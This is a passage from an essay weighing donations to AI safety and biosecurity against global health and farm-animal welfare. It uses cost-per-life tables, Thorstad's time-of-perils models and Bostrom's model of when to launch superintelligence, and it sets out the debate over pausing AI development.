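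Extinction would also end factory farming. If farmed animals' lives are bad on balance and matter a lot morally, the suffering that continues when extinction is prevented has to be subtracted from the benefit to humans. One commenter concluded that only concern for the long-term future could justify existential risk work until factory farming is phased out. This conclusion requires a high moral weight for animals, but a donor who uses such a weight in the animal row has to use it in the AI row too.

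### The AI row with newer figures

Lifland's figure of $4,500 to save a life through global health is still a fair summary, as the cost has barely changed. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists averages for 2022 to 2024 of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for bed nets.

AI may reduce what those donations achieve. A child saved in 2026 gains far less if an AI catastrophe follows in 2035, and later aid may matter less if AI transforms medicine and poor economies. For such reasons, staff at Rethink Priorities cut the estimated value of all work outside AI by 40%, after informally asking several people, some of them at AI laboratories, what seemed right. That discount raises the $4,500 figure to $7,500, which strengthens the case for AI work by less than a factor of two.

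The cost side of the comparison has changed more. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* calls it plausible that AI will become transformative within the coming decade. Lifland had assumed thirty years of spending. If only ten years matter, the cost falls to a third, provided that research can still produce results in that time.

Meanwhile the field has grown, so the next improvement costs more. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a post built around an online calculator, estimates that the field has about 1,100 researchers. If each costs $300,000 a year, the field spends $330 million a year. Doubling that effort for ten years would cost an extra $3.3 billion and, by Wiblin's old rule, remove about 1% of the risk. That cost is almost the same as Lifland's total, because the shorter period offsets the larger field.

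| Assumptions | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| Lifland's original: $3 billion, 10% risk, 1% relative cut | $375 |
| Doubling the field for ten years at $300,000 per researcher | $413 |
| The same at $1 million per researcher | $1,375 |
| $300,000 per researcher, but a 1% risk | $4,125 |
| $300,000 per researcher, 10% risk, a tenth of the effect | $4,125 |
| $300,000 per researcher, 1% risk and a tenth of the effect | $41,250 |

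*The Economics of p(doom)* attributes the 1% risk estimate to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and places it at the very bottom of the range among experts. Even an estimate this low only brings AI down to the level of global health. A tenfold drop in the effect does the same, and is easier to believe because it is the mild end of Todd's range.

Nobody has good evidence about how much AI safety work lowers existential risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* found that the whole field might lower it by 0.03 percentage points or by 3, depending almost entirely on how useful today's research will be against future systems, and acknowledged having no way to settle which. If ten years of work costs $3.3 billion, the average cost per life saved is $1,375 or $14. The next dollar will do less good than the average. If it does a tenth as much, the range becomes roughly $140 to $13,750,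 which includes the cost of saving a life through global health work.

### Which comparisons hold up

For a near-termist who gives no weight to animals, the central estimates still favor AI safety, by a factor of about ten in lives or five in years of life. But that lead depends on an effect that nobody has measured, and a donor who shares Muehlhauser's or Todd's view of the available projects can reasonably put global health first. For anyone who counts animals, whether AI safety ranks above farm reform depends on how many days of human life a better life for a hen is worth, which better data on AI would not settle.

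The biological estimate is in a weaker position, since it beats global health only because Lifland made the published cost so much more optimistic.

The most elaborate recent model also gives existential risk work no clear lead unless the far future counts. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor who values only humans and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of full weight. For this donor, the AI fund scores about 10<sup>30</sup> and GiveWell about 20,000, because averting extinction preserves an immense number of future lives. When Rethink Priorities gives less and less weight to the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes, GiveWell's score hardly changes but the AI fund's turns negative, because in the remaining simulations its grants raise the risk more than they lower it. If that is right, the grants are a bad bet for present people too, once a donor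 distrusts the most hopeful cases.

Rethink Priorities' staff do not publish an AI-work score that counts only people now alive, so their model can't replace Lifland's row. In their *Methodology*, they concede that the share of extinction risk due to AI and the amount of risk a grant can remove are both uncertain assumptions. Lifland and Lewis differed on these same two inputs.

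## How much concern for future people is needed, and for which decisions

On the less favourable estimates, a donor has to care about future people to rank existential risk first, but far less than strong longtermism requires. The concern needed depends on relative costs. If existential risk work costs *c* for each present life it saves, and the best alternative costs *a* per life, the donor should prefer the existential risk work when counting future people multiplies the value of preventing extinction by at least *c*/*a*.

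Lifland calculated that reducing biological risk costs $104,167 per present life saved, before he made the estimate a hundred times more optimistic. Global health work saves a life for $4,500. At the original estimate, reducing biological risk matches that only if its total benefit is about 23 times (104,167 / 4,500) its benefit to people now alive, so the benefit to later generations has to be 22 times as large. If each century brings one generation as large as ours, and all generations count equally, humanity would have to last another 2,200 years. For a donor who gives each future person a tenth of the weight of a living one, it would have to last another 22,000 years.

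| Existential risk estimate | Cost per present life | Multiplier needed to match global health ($4,500) | Multiplier needed to match animal welfare ($450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Lifland's figure | $375 | none | none |
| AI, if the next dollar does a tenth as much | $3,750 | none | 8 |
| AI, if it does a hundredth as much | $37,500 | 8 | 83 |
| Biological risk, published figures | $104,167 | 23 | 231 |

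Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. That range covers every case in the table except the last comparison with animal welfare. He called this a moderate weight and thought common-sense ethics, which already includes concern for future generations, could support it. Lifland agreed, though he thought strong longtermism might make the case easier for people who are unsure how long humanity will last.

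One commenter who had switched careers to work on existential risk probably wouldn't do this work if the future were worth only about ten times as much as the present. This commenter also rated the best work on farm animals and global poverty more highly than Lifland's table does, which raises how much more the future must be worth than the present for existential risk to take priority.

### Whether the future supplies the multiplier

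A long future adds little expected value if humanity is unlikely to reach it. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this point in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth as much as four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

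Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The benefit is *f* × *v*, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it also shortens the future being protected, and the two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human life.

In this model, surviving the present century is worth *v*/*r*, or five centuries if the risk is 20%. If a century holds one generation, counting the future multiplies the value of preventing extinction by 5, but the donor to biosecurity needs a multiplier of 23. Counting years of life raises both numbers, because people now alive have only about 40 years left on average, while a child saved from malaria may have 60. The multiplier from counting the future is then about 12.5, and the donor needs about 35.

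People who believe that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable usually expect the danger to pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. His formulas show how much depends on when the danger passes and how safe the world then becomes:

| Risk of extinction per century | Value of surviving this century, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 5 |
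| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 19 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 1% | 81 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 801 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far or so soon. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries worse. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so merging all nations into one would raise the incentive to prevent extinction at most twentyfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety as extra consumption matters less to them. But in his model the risk comes from consumption, while most people who fear extinction fear new technology.

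These are good reasons to distrust the claims Thorstad is criticizing, that preventing extinction has astronomical value. A donor doesn't need the value to be nearly that high. If the next century is worth twice as much as this one, the one after three times as much, and so on, surviving this century is worth 25 centuries even with a 20% risk every century. That is slightly more than the 23 the biosecurity donor requires.

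*High risk, low reward* also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. This possibility matters most for Lifland's AI estimate. Alexander had observed that longtermists tend to expect AI either to end civilization within a hundred years or to solve its problems. A commenter on Lifland's post similarly contrasted AI, a danger humanity faces once, with nuclear weapons, which will threaten it as long as technological civilization lasts. If advanced AI would make later centuries safe, Thorstad's result no longer limits the value of surviving this one. But the AI would have to protect humanity from the other risks as well as avoid killing everyone.

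In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applied his argument to the study behind Lifland's biological estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had assumed that, without a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the risk, biosecurity would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes and counted only the reduction in this century's risk, since spending today will hardly affect dangers in the distant future. These changes raised the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for global health. With a total risk of 1% per century instead, the cost was between $13 and $50. Someone who gives future people full weight can therefore still prefer to fund global health if they expect high risk to continue.

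A different objection applies only to AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that AI systems replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but would not automatically carry the same moral weight as the loss of 10<sup>23</sup> future lives. Anyone who thinks AI successors would have lives as valuable as ours has to use a much smaller multiplier for lost future lives in an AI takeover than in a pandemic that leaves nobody behind. Most people concerned about AI takeover would reject that premise, but how much concern for the future adds to the case for preventing a takeover still depends on whose future lives count.

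### Donors, careers and public arguments

Alexander replied to Lifland that hardly anyone makes decisions with numbers like these. Ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't consult a cost per year of life. He added that the effective altruism movement spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined, so it wasn't following near-termist calculations either. He thought a perfect philosopher would have to answer many other questions before reaching longtermism, including whether the end of all animal suffering would count in favour of extinction. His own concern rested on the intuition that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

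Anyone who holds this intuition accepts much of Lifland's point, because they consider extinction worse than the deaths it causes. For biosecurity to be the better choice at the published cost, extinction would have to be about as bad as 184 billion deaths. Lifland replied that he would find Alexander's way of introducing the subject less dishonest if it included this intuition, which the original essay had left out.

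Lifland wanted people who work directly on existential risks to have coherent reasons for doing so, and thought they should care about the philosophical arguments. He was less sure how much this mattered for donors, and less sure still for policymakers. The distinction is reasonable. As Shulman and Thornley argue, a government can justify a good deal of prevention by the lives it would save among its own citizens, and an official who never thinks about the far future can still carry it out well. But someone who gives up another career because of the near-termist case alone may later calculate that farm reform would have done as much good.

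The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought the choice Lifland posed was somewhat unreal. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an essay for his newsletter Slow Boring, he called the idea of prioritizing "a little bit fake", because one person quickly runs out of useful things to do about AI. He wrote five columns a week, and he thought repeating himself about AI wouldn't help anyone. He was doing almost everything he could about the risk, which was very little, and he also gave 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund. He had written more about pandemics than about AI simply because he had specific pandemic policies to recommend.

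Yglesias also argued that the dispute over AI is about facts. If researchers studying a bed net programme discovered a malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within decades, they would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't have to convert anyone to the philosophy that had led them to study malaria. This argument is persuasive about whether to care, but it doesn't tell anyone how to divide money once each option has a price. Yglesias doubted that this problem arose much in practice. He had never seen anyone claim to have a plan with a high probability of averting extinction and to need another $75 million to carry it out, and he thought that anyone in that position could get the money.

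Lifland accepted this reasoning for a columnist but not for most people choosing careers, who can't work full-time on two causes. He thought that strongly recommending a career in existential risk might require some longtermism, although society should do more about the risks even without longtermism. Yglesias found the movement's focus on careers "a bit eccentric", since most people are too old to be choosing one, but he agreed that his argument didn't apply to career choice.

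Concern for the future also affects which risk to work on. On Twitter, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked whether the danger of AI killing everyone wasn't a powerful enough argument without appealing to future people. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered that considering the future changes how risks rank against each other. In his view, even the worst engineered pandemic would probably leave about 0.01% of humanity alive to rebuild, while a hostile AI would leave nobody. That difference matters mainly to people who give weight to later generations.

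MacAskill gave a more strategic reason to tell people about the future. In his comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he argued that a movement should promote its goals rather than the means that currently serve them, because circumstances change. People who cut back on meat for their health may eat less beef and more chicken, which is worse for animals. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to a clean source of energy. Similarly, people who join only because they fear dying from AI may drift away if AI progress slows. They may also ignore the danger that humanity controls AI successfully but uses it to make bad values permanent. He also warned that they might come to favour faster AI. This warning matters most, because present and future people's interests may conflict over how fast to develop AI.

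### How fast to build AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, examines this choice from the point of view of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

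He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

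(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%.

Since safety research may lower the risk over time, Bostrom then asks how long to wait. Let *p* be the initial risk, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, *m*<sub>0</sub> the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that gives present people the most expected years is

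*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or zero when this is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

These cuts are relative, so in the middle column a 10% risk falls to 9% after a year. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if the reduction in risk outweighs the ordinary deaths that occur during that year. With an initial risk of 10% or 20%, the risk has to fall by about two percentage points. Slow safety progress never reaches that rate, and fast progress soon leaves too little risk to justify another year of waiting.

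In Bostrom's model, caring less about distant years generally favours waiting, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also favours waiting, while giving priority to the old, sick and poor favours speed. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

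He says that his analysis leaves out future generations and does not by itself support any particular policy. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, while a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers. In a discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible ethical view.

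A small concern for the future changes the best time to launch. One reader adapted Bostrom's formula to people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With an initial risk of 10% that falls by a tenth each year, the original formula favours launching immediately, while the adapted version allows a wait of about six and a half years, which halves the risk. In the same example, some delay becomes worthwhile once the future is worth about 37 times the ordinary remaining lives of everyone now alive, which is well within Todd's range of 10 to 100.

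*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also found a gap between private and shared interests. Humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the case for slowing AI is much weaker if future people don't count. The priority would then be to make the present generation immortal, and AI is probably the best way to do that. He used a rough table from ChatGPT in which 86% of people now alive die within 50 years. If building AI safely would take that long, he reasoned, people who care only about the present generation should rush ahead at any extinction risk below about 50%. He also considered a rule to slow down only when each year of delay removes more than one percentage point of risk. A society that accepted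 a 1% risk of extinction every year would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century.

Habryka didn't endorse ignoring future people. He put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone well above 50%, and he guessed that rushing the way companies were would be foolish even for someone who cared only about the present.

Another participant replied that the gamble wouldn't recur every year, because the choice between safety and long life arises mainly once, over AI. They also thought the one-point rule would justify far more caution than the world is likely to show, and gave only about a 7% chance that spending and delay would come near the level it supports. In their view, much larger investments in safety would easily make sense, and so, probably, would a delay of about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI, especially if people could use weaker AI systems to reduce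 deaths during it. A very long pause would not. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks the initial risk is high and expects safety research to lower it. In Bostrom's simplest model, about 22% of people now alive die during a ten-year wait, so the wait can't be worthwhile when the initial risk is only 10%. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years.

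In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what people want. Many people care about later generations, and few would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström thinks anyone who launches superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This objection still matters if future people have no moral weight, because it concerns the right of living people to refuse a gamble with their lives.

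Another reader found a related problem in how the model adds up years. Bostrom notes that the risk *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model would then count it as an improvement to kill 96% of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would accept that trade on other people's behalf.

The possibility of very long lives changes a donor's comparison between AI safety and global health much less than it changes the case for delay. A child whom a bed net saves in 2026 could also live for 1,400 years if AI goes well, so the value of preventing a death rises by a similar factor for malaria and AI. The child's extra decades of ordinary life would then hardly matter, and AI's advantage over global health in Lifland's table would return from about six and a half to about twelve. Delay is different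 because anyone who dies while waiting loses the long life as well as the ordinary one. A near-termist can therefore fund research that makes AI safer and oppose a long pause without contradiction.
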